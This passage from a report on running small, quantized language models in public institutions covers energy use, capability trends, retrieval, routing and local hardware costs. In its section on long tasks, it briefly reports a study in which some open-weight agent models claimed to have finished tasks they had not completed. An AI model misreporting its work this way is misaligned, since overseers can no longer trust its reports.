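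The models got the better scores on the kind of data developers had fine-tuned them on. Their scores fell on unfamiliar data for the same task. The report's tables don't show by how much, which matters because a town hall's letters are very different from BBC articles. The result is good evidence for using a specialised model where an office can fine-tune and test it on its own documents, but much weaker evidence for using a downloaded model without doing so.

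### Does quantization always save energy?

Other studies have found that quantization saves energy, sometimes more than in the UNESCO report. The review by Masthan Ali and colleagues cites an independent test in which AWQ and similar methods cut the energy per prompt of Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of 2 to 2.5. *Sustainable LLM Inference for Edge AI* (2025) measured savings of 52 and 54 per cent for two models with about 1 billion and 0.5 billion parameters on a small, low-power computer. Yang and Armour found that 8-bit parameters saved about a quarter of the energy on busy machines.

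But quantization can increase energy use. In *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026), a study of models that repair faulty program code, AWQ cut memory use by 64 to 74 per cent but raised energy use by 34 to 142 per cent. A 3-bit method used up to 16 times as much energy as the original model. Energy use closely followed running time, so the likely cause is the extra work of converting the rounded numbers back before each calculation. Well-designed software does this quickly while it waits for data from memory, but when software and hardware are poorly matched, the conversion can take more time than reading fewer bytes saves. *Green LLM Techniques in Action* (2026), which tested an application from industry, found that 4-bit quantization saved energy on only one of two data sets and 8-bit on neither.

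A quantized model can also use less energy per token but need more tokens. Abkin and colleagues had 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B carry out 29 coding and data-analysis tasks as agents, and charged the energy of failed attempts to the successful ones. Leaving aside the energy used outside the model's own calls, the comparison is:

energy per completed task = energy per token × tokens per completed task

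On average, the 4-bit versions of this model and a second one used 6 to 16 per cent less energy per token. In one task, a query that summarised sales by type of customer, the first model's 4-bit version used 14 per cent less energy per token but wrote 59 per cent more tokens, and used 29 per cent more energy in total. Both versions succeeded every time. On another task, the 4-bit version used 3.5 times as much energy because it made malformed requests to its tools, reran tests that had already passed, or gave wrong answers and had to start again.

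Most offices will use a small model to produce one answer at a time. On balance, the evidence suggests that shrinking the model saves energy in this case, provided the software is suitable. The memory saving is much more dependable, and it matters more to an institution with one modest computer.

### The "90 per cent" headline

The UNESCO report's summary says that replacing a large general-purpose model with smaller, task-specific ones cut energy use by up to 90 per cent "while maintaining strong performance", but that figure comes from a different calculation that combines two changes.

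The team measured the energy Llama needed to explain reinforcement learning in 300 words, and multiplied it by 350 million, their estimate of how many such questions ChatGPT receives each day. They repeated this for quantized and small models, and for 150-word answers.

| Model | 300-word answer | 150-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 278.5 MWh a day | 141.0 MWh a day |
| Quantized version | 133.9 MWh a day | 65.4 MWh a day |
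| Small model | 60.5 MWh a day | 29.0 MWh a day |

Using the small model alone saves 78 per cent of the energy, and the saving reaches 90 per cent only if the model also writes half as much. The report does not name the small model or score its explanations. All the small models in the report's appendix summarise, translate or answer questions about a passage, so the claim of strong performance comes from other tasks. The task-specific tests would have supported a higher saving of 93 per cent (15 times less energy), but only for narrow jobs on familiar data.

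The scale of the calculation is also wrong. The report says 278.5 MWh would supply 38,000 British homes for a day, at 7.4 kWh each. Dividing that energy by 350 million requests gives 0.8 Wh per answer from an 8-billion-parameter model, more than twice the 0.34 Wh the report quotes for an average ChatGPT query.

This is probably because the team ran one request at a time. The RTX 3090 Ti can read about 1,000 GB per second from memory, so with a 16 GB model it can generate at most about 63 tokens per second. A 300-word answer, or about 400 tokens, then takes at least 6.4 seconds and uses 0.8 Wh at the card's rated 450 watts. A data centre would use far less energy per answer because its chips serve many users at once. At 0.34 Wh each, the 350 million requests would use 119 MWh, less than half of what small models and shorter answers could save according to the report.

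The percentages are more useful than the number of homes, but mainly for an office with one computer and few users, because the team seems to have tested the models in that setting.

The report's yearly total for ChatGPT has a separate error. It says that a billion queries a day at 0.34 Wh add up to roughly 310 GWh a year, as much as three million people in Ethiopia use. In fact:

1 billion × 0.34 Wh × 365 = 124 GWh

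The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, also gives 124 GWh. About 1.3 million Ethiopians use that much, at the report's figure of 96 kWh each. The 310 GWh total would be right for 2.5 billion queries a day, the number OpenAI reported in July 2025 according to TechSpot, but the UNESCO report uses one billion. The Star's *Study* (2025), an article in a Malaysian newspaper, repeats the wrong total, along with a saving of nearly 90 per cent "without a drop in performance".

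### How fast small models have improved

The UNESCO team tested a model from July 2024, and small models have improved a great deal since. The best-known measure of this progress comes from Han, Liu and Sun (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They take a reference family of models and work out how many parameters it would need to match a given model's benchmark scores:

capability density = parameters the reference family would need ÷ the model's actual parameters

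An 8-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 16-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Across open models released since 2023, the highest density grew exponentially at about 0.7 per cent a day, doubling about every 99 days. If that rate continued, a model with about 6 billion parameters would match a 70-billion-parameter model from a year earlier.

The AI Index, an annual review from Stanford University, points to a similar rate. According to Scientific American, it found that a modern model can match one 100 times larger from two years before, which works out to a doubling every 3.6 months. However, Han and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. Their team also has an interest in the result because it develops the MiniCPM series of small models, according to Tsinghua University.

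Individual models show both the progress and its limits. Epoch AI compiled these scores. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of academic and professional subjects.

| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | 26% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | not disclosed | 60% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% | 74% |
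| Hunyuan-4B | August 2025 | 4 billion | 61% | 52% |

GPQA questions have four options, so Llama 3.1 8B did little better than guessing. Ten months later, a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek's R1 matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been one of the best models the previous autumn. But the DeepSeek model reasons at length before it answers, so it may use more energy per answer than Llama despite being the same size. Hunyuan-4B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA but scored 25 points lower on the broader test.

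In August 2025, Epoch AI concluded that one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models of any size trailed the frontier by four months on average, but many of these models are too large for a single card.

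Newer research suggests that the rapid gains apply only to some abilities. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, from the well known to the very obscure, such as the year a minor museum opened. A model has to store facts like these, whereas it can work out the answer to a mathematics problem. Earlier experiments suggest that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so 8 billion parameters can hold at most about 2 to 4 GB of facts.

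Among 93 open-weight models, size alone explained 91 per cent of the variation in factual scores. Li then checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. If factual knowledge followed the densing law, scores would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, they rose by only 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from no change. The questions favour obscure facts, so the result is weaker evidence about common knowledge. But *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern with different tests. Knowledge rose more consistently with size than reasoning did, and models with only 3 or 4 billion parameters had competitive reasoning scores.

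Small models can still improve quickly on practical tests of knowledge. In *CyberCertBench* (2026), which uses questions from cybersecurity certification exams, newer models with 14 to 32 billion parameters did about as well as much larger models from earlier generations. Professional exams test widely taught material and some reasoning, so better training can help more with them than with isolated facts, such as the opening date of a museum.

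A computer bought today should therefore run noticeably better models next year in the same memory, especially for tasks where the model is given the text it needs, such as summarising a letter or filling in a form. Those models will probably not know many more obscure facts. A mixture-of-experts design does not avoid this limit, because the computer has to hold all of the model's parameters, and Li found that their total number is a better predictor of what the model knows than the number it uses for each token.

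## What smaller models do worse

A good small model of 2026 can draft a letter, summarise a report or answer a common question about as well as the leading models of 2025. It does noticeably worse with obscure facts, long chains of actions, very long documents and languages with little text online. There are partial remedies for all of these weaknesses, including sending the hardest requests to a larger model.

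### How many requests a small model can handle

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tried to count the requests that local models can answer. They ran more than 20 open-weight models on about a million questions. Half were prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, nearly half were reasoning questions, and the rest came from two multiple-choice exams. They counted a model as local if it had up to 20 billion active parameters, which includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model that needs far more memory than most office computers have.

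Their headline result is that local models can answer 88.7 per cent of the questions. To get this figure, the team counted a question as answered if the best of the models for that question succeeded. An office can't do this, because it would have to know the right answer before choosing the model. The method also flatters the models on multiple-choice exams. One of the exams has ten options per question, and if 20 programs guessed at random, at least one would be right 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Single models did much worse:

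| Model | Questions answered successfully |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.4% |
| Best of 20+ models for each question | 88.7% |

These averages seem to give the four sets of questions equal weight, so the exams count for half the result although they supplied under 4 per cent of the questions. The best single local model succeeded on 88.9 per cent of the ChatGPT prompts, compared with 64.9 per cent of the reasoning questions. The first figure is more relevant to an office. But an answer to a chat prompt counted as a success if another AI model judged it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, so it could pass even if both answers were wrong. The main tests also covered only single questions, without follow-ups.

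The study is named after its measure of efficiency, the share of successful answers divided by the chip's average power draw. This rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, as the success rate of the best local model tripled and the power fell by about 40 per cent. The measure is convenient but can mislead a buyer. A model that is right half the time at 50 watts scores higher than one that is right 90 per cent of the time at 100 watts, though most clinics would prefer the second. The measure also leaves out how long an answer takes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report success per joule, on which Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip scored 1.6 to 2.3 times as high as Apple's M4 Max with the same models, even when both handled one request at a time.

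### Factual knowledge

Model size matters most for recalling facts. In Li's test of 93 open-weight models, described above, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score, so halving a model's size lowers the score by about 5 points. A tenfold reduction lowers it by 7 points for the best-known facts and by almost 30 for moderately obscure ones, where the loss is largest. A small model can usually name a country's capital, but it is much less likely to state correctly when one of the country's provincial universities opened.

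Reasoning before answering improves factual recall only slightly. Li tested 30 models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning raised scores by an average of 2.3 points but made no difference on the most obscure facts. Reasoning can help a model recall something it partly learned, but it can't supply a date the model never stored.

The estimate that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter comes from two sets of experiments. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on synthetic facts and measured how many the models could reproduce. As *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) summarises their results, a model stores about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appears 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit if each appears 100 times. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) got a higher figure, 3.6 bits, with a different method and models of up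 to 1.5 billion parameters. Models are least likely to retain facts that seldom appear in the training text.

Quantization can reduce the budget further. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found that 8-bit storage has a negligible effect on capacity, while 4-bit storage cuts it from 2 bits per parameter to about 0.7. This suggests a rough comparison for a computer with 16 GB available for the model:

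| Storage | Parameters that fit | Bits of fact per parameter | Total capacity for facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8 billion | 2 | 2 GB |
| 8-bit | 16 billion | 2 | 4 GB |
| 4-bit | 32 billion | 0.7 | 2.8 GB |

If those figures hold for real models, an office that needs facts should prefer the 8-bit version of a mid-sized model. The 4-bit version of a larger model still stores more facts than the uncompressed small one, and it probably reasons better than either. The exact numbers are uncertain because they come from synthetic data, but they fit the main finding of *Saying, Not Knowing* that heavily quantized small models still write rare words they can no longer define. A user who sees the right technical term in an answer may wrongly assume that the model can define it.

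A model that lacks a fact may also invent one. The testing company Artificial Analysis found in *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) that two small models matched the low and medium settings of OpenAI's GPT-5 on its general index but were far behind on its factual test. The factual test, scored from −100 to 100, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining to answer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored −45, while GPT-5 scored −10. Qwen's 397-billion-parameter version scored −30.

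Small models can at least get better at declining questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, a page of results for a model released in August 2026, reports that the model answered 17.3 per cent of questions on the factual test correctly. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 29 per cent of the time and mostly declined otherwise. Out of 1,000 questions, that means about 173 right answers, 237 wrong ones and 590 refusals, so when the model did answer these hard questions, it was still wrong more often than right. The score would be about −6, a large improvement on the April models, though the test may have changed in between. Most of the improvement probably comes from declining more often, since knowledge hardly grows when model size is fixed.

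### Retrieval as a remedy for missing facts

Retrieval gives the model the facts it needs along with the question, so that it doesn't have to remember them. In a typical system:

1. Software splits the institution's documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It converts the user's question in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers.
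3. It adds those passages to the prompt and tells the model to answer from them.

A housing office could store its allocation rules this way and replace the file whenever the rules change, without retraining the model. Li cites a 2023 study by Alex Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts that models could not recall. *Archi* (2026) describes a more recent system that answers questions about computing operations at CERN's CMS particle physics experiment. With retrieval, the best set-up using an open-weight Qwen model matched GPT-5.3 and scored slightly below GPT-5.5. Human judges found its answers correct and useful on average. Letting the model search several times gave better answers than a single search, but took longer.

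The CMS system ran on H200 data-centre chips, so it shows that an open model with good documents can perform about as well as a closed one, but not that a laptop can do the same job. Retrieval also fails if the search returns the wrong passage, and many institutions will find that they have only paper copies of their rules or versions that contradict each other. Retrieval also uses more energy, because the model has to process the extra passages. For a public office, where most questions concern its own rules and services, retrieval is still likely to be a better investment than a larger model.

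### Long tasks and tool use

An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as opening a file, searching it and filling in a form. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, then:

probability of finishing = (probability of each step)^(number of steps)

A model that gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time finishes a 20-step task 90 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it finishes only 67 per cent of the time. A difference that a user would barely notice in single answers can therefore make an agent unusable. These figures are too pessimistic for real agents, which can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, but weaker models notice mistakes less reliably.

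Terminal-Bench tests how well models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. On version 2.1, the small model Qwen3.8 27B completed 79.8 per cent of the tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 91.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so the small model failed more than twice as often. On version 4.1, which is much harder, the small model completed 5.6 per cent. It scored 48 per cent on each of two tests closer to office work, one on bank customer service and the other on workflows in online business software. An institution could use such a model to prepare work for a person to check, but not to update benefit records unattended.

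Clearer instructions can prevent some of the failures. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on multi-step tasks, using written instructions called skills. Some models reported that they had finished although they had not written the documentation or the test script. The team fixed this by listing every required file in the skill's description. They also defined a file-name placeholder that the instructions had left unexplained. Weaker models often fail to guess such details, as a capable model would. Size was not decisive, though. Qwen3.8 27B had the best score for judgment of all the open-weight models, several of which are many times larger, and the team chose it as the gateway's main model.

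Reasoning also matters more for hard tasks than for simple ones. In April, turning reasoning off lowered Qwen3.5 27B's score on the general index from 42 to 37 and cut the amount of text it wrote by three quarters. On a newer version of the index with harder tests, turning it off lowered Qwen3.8 27B's score from 20 to 10.

### Long documents

Small models now accept very long texts. Qwen3.8 27B takes 256,000 tokens, or about 384 pages, but how well it handles them depends on the task. According to Artificial Analysis, it scored 82.0 per cent on a general test of reasoning across long documents, but only 22.8 per cent on a medical one. It scored 16.4 per cent on a test of professional documents, where an answer counts only if it meets every requirement.

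Hard tests lower every model's score, so the medical result doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the model's size. A model's token limit is, however, a poor guide to whether it understands what it reads, as the result demonstrates. A clinic that wants summaries of long patient files should test the model on its own files and have a doctor check what the summaries leave out.

Small models handle long files better when staff ask about one chapter at a time or use retrieval to select the relevant pages, which also reduces the memory the computer needs. Neither approach works well when the answer depends on comparing many parts of the file, as when a medicine on page 12 conflicts with an allergy on page 300.

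### Unfamiliar inputs and the side effects of compression

Benchmark scores tend to overstate how well a model will do with an institution's own material. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot obtain. It compared the best open models of any size. The difference between public and private tests may be larger for small models, given Epoch AI's warning about benchmark tuning.

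Fine-tuning on local examples is the usual way to improve a small model on a narrow task, and it can work very well. But the UNESCO report's specialised models lost accuracy on unfamiliar data for the same task, and an office that fine-tunes a model on last year's letters should expect the same when a new benefit or form appears. Fine-tuning can also make a model lose earlier knowledge; Li cites a 2025 study in which models retained fewer facts after each stage of fine-tuning. Testing the model every few months on a few hundred recent examples kept out of training would catch most of these losses.

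Compression can weaken safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid treating people unfairly. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that 4-bit models were largely as trustworthy as the originals, while 3-bit models were significantly less so. Pruning did more damage than moderate quantization. The ordinary 4-bit files that most offices would download are therefore a reasonable choice, but compressing a model further to fit an old computer is riskier than general benchmarks suggest.

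Average accuracy can also hide a loss that falls on one group. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi et al., 2020) found that compressing image-recognition models hardly changed overall accuracy but disproportionately raised errors for groups that were rare in the training data. The size of this effect may differ in language models, but the mechanism probably carries over, because compression discards what matters least to the average result. An institution that serves minorities should compare error rates by group on the compressed version it will use.

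### Languages with little training data

These losses add up in languages with little training text. Models retain a fact less well when it appears rarely in training, and these languages have few texts on any subject. Software that splits text into tokens also tends to break their words into more pieces, so the same sentence takes longer to process, uses more energy and fills more of the model's token limit.

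For a language with plenty of text, a small model may be enough. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) found that size alone was a poor predictor of quality on German administrative tasks. But *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge in 17 African languages, found that the best open model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, reached only 63 per cent of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both models are now old and newer ones should score higher, but a gap this large is a reason not to rely on English results.

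Translating the questions into English first narrowed the gap for English-centred models such as Gemma, so an office could combine a small translation model with a small general one. But each step adds errors, and the translation model has to work well enough in the language to translate names, legal terms and doses correctly.

Quantization affects languages unequally too. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* that performance fell most in languages with non-Latin scripts. In Japanese, automatic tests showed an average drop of 1.7 per cent, but human evaluators reported a 16 per cent drop on realistic prompts. Amharic and Khmer have far less text online than Japanese, so a ministry that works in either language can't assume that a 4-bit model is nearly as good as the original, and needs native speakers to compare the two.

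A small model trained for particular languages can beat much larger general ones. *Sunflower* (2025), from the Ugandan non-profit Sunbird AI, presents two models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, built by training Qwen3 further on Ugandan languages. They achieved the best comprehension of any model in most of the country's languages. Leading general models do well in the most widely spoken African languages, such as Swahili, but their coverage of smaller ones is uneven. Their greater size helps little in a language if their training included almost no text in it. Specialisation requires text in the language and speakers to check the results, which a university or national agency is much better placed to organise than a district office.

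The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that AI answers questions about public services better in English-speaking countries. Part of the reason may be that governments in those countries have published more about their services online. In that case, a model that handles the local language better would not be enough, and an institution would also need a system that retrieves its own country's rules. Otherwise, a resident who asks how to register a birth may get a fluent answer that describes another country's procedure.

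### How far small models trail the frontier

A common way to measure the gap is to ask how long ago the best available model achieved the same score. The main estimates are:

| Date of estimate | Models | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | those that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
| October 2025 | best open-weight models of any size | about 3 months |
| April 2026 | open models under 32 billion parameters | about 8 months behind GPT-5's lower settings |
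| May 2026 | best open-weight models of any size | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B | at least 5 months |
| October 2026 | best open-weight models of any size, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the estimates for October 2025, May 2026 and October 2026. The April figure comes from the comparison with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

The estimate for August 2026 combines two comparisons. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used data from 17 June to show that GLM-5.2, a large open model, matched a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, so GPT-5.4 must date from early March or before. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reported that the Qwen model scored one point below GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters. Qwen3.8 27B came out on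 14 August, more than five months after GPT-5.4.

The lag for models that run on one graphics card has therefore stayed between about five months and a year. It may have shortened slightly, but the estimates are too few to establish a trend, and they use different tests. For open models of any size, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. All these estimates depend on what the tests measure. On tests of factual knowledge, a small model may never catch up with a large one from the year before.

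Scores also depend on the version of the index. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August but scores 20 on the current version, because Artificial Analysis replaced the tests with harder ones. The model is still well above the median of 11 for open models of similar size.

An office that buys a computer and regularly replaces the model it runs will stay roughly the same distance behind the frontier. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* found that the best open model for a laptop with 128 GB of memory scored 4.7 times as high in May 2026 as in May 2024. The article says intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, which reads too much into a test score, but the improvement on unchanged hardware is real. An office that never replaces its model falls behind quickly. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* now ranks that model 106th of 248, down from 28th of 165 at its release in February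 2026. The model still does everything it did in February, so its lower rank matters only if the office's needs have grown.

### Sending hard requests to a larger model

Routing can save money by using software to send each request to either a small model or a large one. In a made-up example, an office receives 1,000 requests, 800 easy and 200 hard. The small model answers 95 per cent of the easy requests and 40 per cent of the hard ones correctly, and costs 0.1 cents per request. The large model answers 97 and 85 per cent correctly, and costs 1 cent per request. The router correctly sends 80 per cent of the hard requests to the large model, but also sends it 10 per cent of the easy ones by mistake.

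- The small model answers 720 easy requests and gets 684 right.
- The large model answers 80 easy requests and gets about 78 right.
- The large model answers 160 hard requests and gets 136 right.
- The small model answers 40 hard requests and gets 16 right.

| Approach | Right answers | Requests to the large model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 840 | 0 | $1.00 |
| Large model only | 946 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
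| Router | 914 | 240 | $3.16 |
| 240 requests chosen at random | 865 | 240 | $3.16 |

The router costs about a third as much as using the large model for everything, and closes 70 per cent of the gap in accuracy. Most of this benefit comes from recognising hard requests, since sending the same number of requests to the large model at random would add only 25 right answers. There were still 24 errors on hard requests that the router missed, and these may be the requests where a mistake does the most harm.

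Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated routing 80.2 million requests between four small models on Apple chips and Qwen3-235B on a data-centre chip. A perfect router cut energy use by 80.4 per cent and cost by 73.8 per cent compared with sending everything to the large model. A router with 80 per cent accuracy cut energy use by 64.3 per cent and cost by 59.0 per cent, and one with 60 per cent accuracy cut them by 48.4 and 44.5 per cent. The researchers consider 80 per cent accuracy realistic, citing earlier work that achieved 70 to 85 per cent.

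An ordinary office would probably save less than that. The simulation assumes that misrouted requests always go to the large model, so mistakes waste energy but never produce a worse answer. Real routers also send some hard requests to the small model. In addition, the large model's chip handled only 16 requests at once. A busier commercial server would use less energy per request, leaving less to save.

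A router can estimate a request's difficulty with a small classifier trained on past requests, or it can have the small model answer several times and pass the request on if the answers disagree. The second method uses more energy and misses errors that the model makes consistently. An office with few technical staff may do better with fixed rules, such as handling letter sorting and questions about opening hours locally and sending appeals to the large model or a member of staff. Employees can understand such rules and correct them when they fail.

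Routing also needs an internet connection and permission to send the request outside the institution. If a rural clinic loses its connection, the small model can still handle routine requests, but the hard ones have to wait or go to a nurse.

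## Running a model locally or renting it

A model that runs in the building keeps working when the internet connection fails. For most public offices it is also the more expensive way to get an answer, and it often uses more electricity than a data centre would. There are four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who owns the hardware | Works without internet | How the institution pays |
|---|---|---|---|
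| Phone or laptop | the institution or its staff | yes | once for the device, then for electricity |
| Shared server in the building | the institution | yes | hardware, electricity and upkeep |
| Rented server | a cloud company | no | by the hour, busy or idle |
| Commercial service | the provider | no | by the token |

The first three options need an open-weight model and someone who can install it. The fourth needs just an account and is the only way to use closed models such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

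### Why a busy data centre uses less energy per token

Batching saves energy because many users share each reading of the model's parameters from memory. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, estimates the saving for a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. Each reading takes about 1.1 joules with data-centre memory and 3.9 joules with ordinary graphics memory, based on measurements of memory chips from 2017. A data-centre chip serving 32 people at once therefore spends about 0.03 joules of memory energy on each person's token, compared with 3.9 joules for one person running the model at a desk.

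Memory accounts for only part of the saving. When Yang and Armour stopped batching requests on their eight-chip server, it generated one-eleventh as many tokens per second but still drew two-thirds as much power, which is why the energy per token rose so much.

The effect of processing many requests at once is at least as large on cheap hardware. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card, with one request at a time. The card drew 119 watts and generated 57 tokens per second. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the card's successor, the RTX 5060 Ti, with 128 requests at once. It drew 128 watts and generated about 2,100 tokens per second, so each token took about 34 times less energy. The newer card's faster memory explains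 only a small part of the difference.

An office server can batch requests too, but a single office seldom sends enough at once. If 200 employees make 2,000 requests in an eight-hour day, one arrives every 14.4 seconds on average. If each takes 10 seconds to answer, the average number in progress is 10 ÷ 14.4, or about 0.7. Even in an hour three times as busy, the server would handle only about two requests at once, so it would use nearly as much energy per token as a single-user machine.

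A small model on a desktop computer can use about as little energy per answer as a large one in a data centre. At 2.48 joules per token, the 7-billion-parameter model on the RTX 4060 Ti uses 0.34 Wh for a 500-token answer, counting only the graphics card. OpenAI gives the same figure for an average ChatGPT query. The small model would use far less energy per answer in a busy data centre.

### A desktop that draws 300 watts

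Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), published in October, reports the power that the company's Mac Studio desktops draw while they run language models. The peak was about 300 watts for the newest version, with the M5 Ultra chip. According to Adolf, Apple's tables give a speed of 19.69 tokens per second for Qwen 3.8 27B at 16 bits. So:

- 300 watts ÷ 19.69 tokens per second = 15.2 joules per token
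- 15.2 joules × 500 tokens = 7,600 joules, or about 2.1 Wh

Peak power is higher than average power, so this figure is an upper limit on the energy needed to write the answer. Few offices would run the model at 16 bits. At 4 bits, the computer reads about a quarter as many bytes per token, which Adolf expects to cut the energy by a factor of three or four, to between 0.5 and 0.7 Wh.

The previous version, with the M3 Ultra chip, peaked at about 200 watts and generated 12.46 tokens per second, or 16 joules per token. The new computer is much faster but hardly more efficient. Model size affects energy per token more than the newer chip does. Mistral Medium 3.5, a dense model with 128 billion parameters, ran at 7.7 tokens per second on the M5 Ultra, so a 500-token answer takes up to 5.4 Wh.

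Speed is a more immediate problem for an office than energy. At 19.69 tokens per second, each answer takes 25 seconds, so the desktop could generate only about 1,130 answers in eight hours of continuous use. To serve 200 people, it would need a compressed model, batching or both.

Staff who give the model long documents also need a computer that processes prompts quickly. In a test by the website Tom's Hardware, a small desktop with Nvidia's GB10 chip used less energy for a whole task than a Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip. The Nvidia machine generated text more slowly, but it processed the prompt so much faster that it finished first. Knoop and Holtmann found a similar difference between graphics cards. With 8,000-token prompts and eight requests at once, the RTX 5060 Ti took 9.7 seconds to produce its first token, while the top gaming card, the RTX 5090, took less than half a second.

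A model that does not fit in fast memory runs much more slowly and uses more energy. Yang and Armour ran two such models with more than half of their parameters in the computer's slower main memory. The runs took 7 to 19 times longer than expected from the models' active parameters, and used roughly 2 to 7 times more energy per token.

### What local servers have achieved

Khalil, Heilles and colleagues (2025), in *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs*, built a server for small businesses around one RTX 5090 graphics card in a modest computer with a four-core processor and 16 GB of memory. The server ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, at about 6.6 bits per parameter. A single user waited 0.17 seconds for the first token and got 192 tokens per second, which is faster than many commercial services.

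With four users, each got only 47 tokens per second, and a full answer took 58 seconds on average instead of 10. The server produced 188 tokens per second in total, no more than it did for one user, even though the team had set it up to process requests in batches. They suggest 8 to 12 simultaneous requests as the best compromise between using the card fully and keeping waits short.

The serving software is probably a large part of the reason. Khalil and colleagues used llama.cpp, a program popular for personal use, and acknowledge that alternatives such as vLLM might do much better. Knoop and Holtmann used vLLM on the same type of card, with an 8-billion-parameter model and prompts of about 2,000 tokens. Sixteen users got about 57 tokens per second each, and 64 users got 28 each.

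| Card and model | Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, Qwen3-30B-A3B (llama.cpp) | 1 | 192 | not reported |
| RTX 5090, Qwen3-30B-A3B (llama.cpp) | 4 | 47 | not reported |
| RTX 5090, Qwen3-8B (vLLM) | 16 | 57 | about 265 W |
| RTX 5090, Qwen3-8B (vLLM) | 64 | 28 | about 325 W |
| RTX 5060 Ti, Qwen3-8B (vLLM) | 16 | 24 | about 140 W |
| RTX 4060 Ti, 18 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | 1 | 57 to 329 | 63 to 130 W |

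The power figures cover the card alone. Those for vLLM follow from the reported speed and energy per token.

The result for the RTX 5060 Ti, a graphics card that costs about $500, may be the most useful one for a poor institution. The card served 16 people at once at 24 tokens per second each, which is faster than most people read. If an 8-billion-parameter model is good enough for the work, the graphics card need not be a large expense.

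All these tests used artificial workloads, and none reports how often the servers broke down or how much time anyone spent looking after them.

The tests also provide little information about idle time, which can account for most of the electricity a lightly used machine consumes. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, the card drew between 12 and 26 watts while a model was loaded but not in use. In the study's example of a user who requests 100 answers a day, each 300 tokens long, the most efficient model would save 6.7 kWh a year, worth about €2, compared with the least efficient. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model would use about 7.5 kWh a year for those answers, while leaving the card on all year at its idle 20 watts would use about 170 kWh. Switching the computer off at night therefore saves far more electricity than choosing a smaller model.

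Idle power varies widely between machines. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling measured less than 10 watts at idle for an entire M3 Ultra desktop.

### The bill for an office of 200 people

Suppose 200 employees together make 2,000 requests a day, 250 working days a year. Each request has a 1,500-token prompt, including some retrieved passages, and a 500-token answer. That comes to 500,000 requests a year, with 750 million input tokens and 250 million output tokens.

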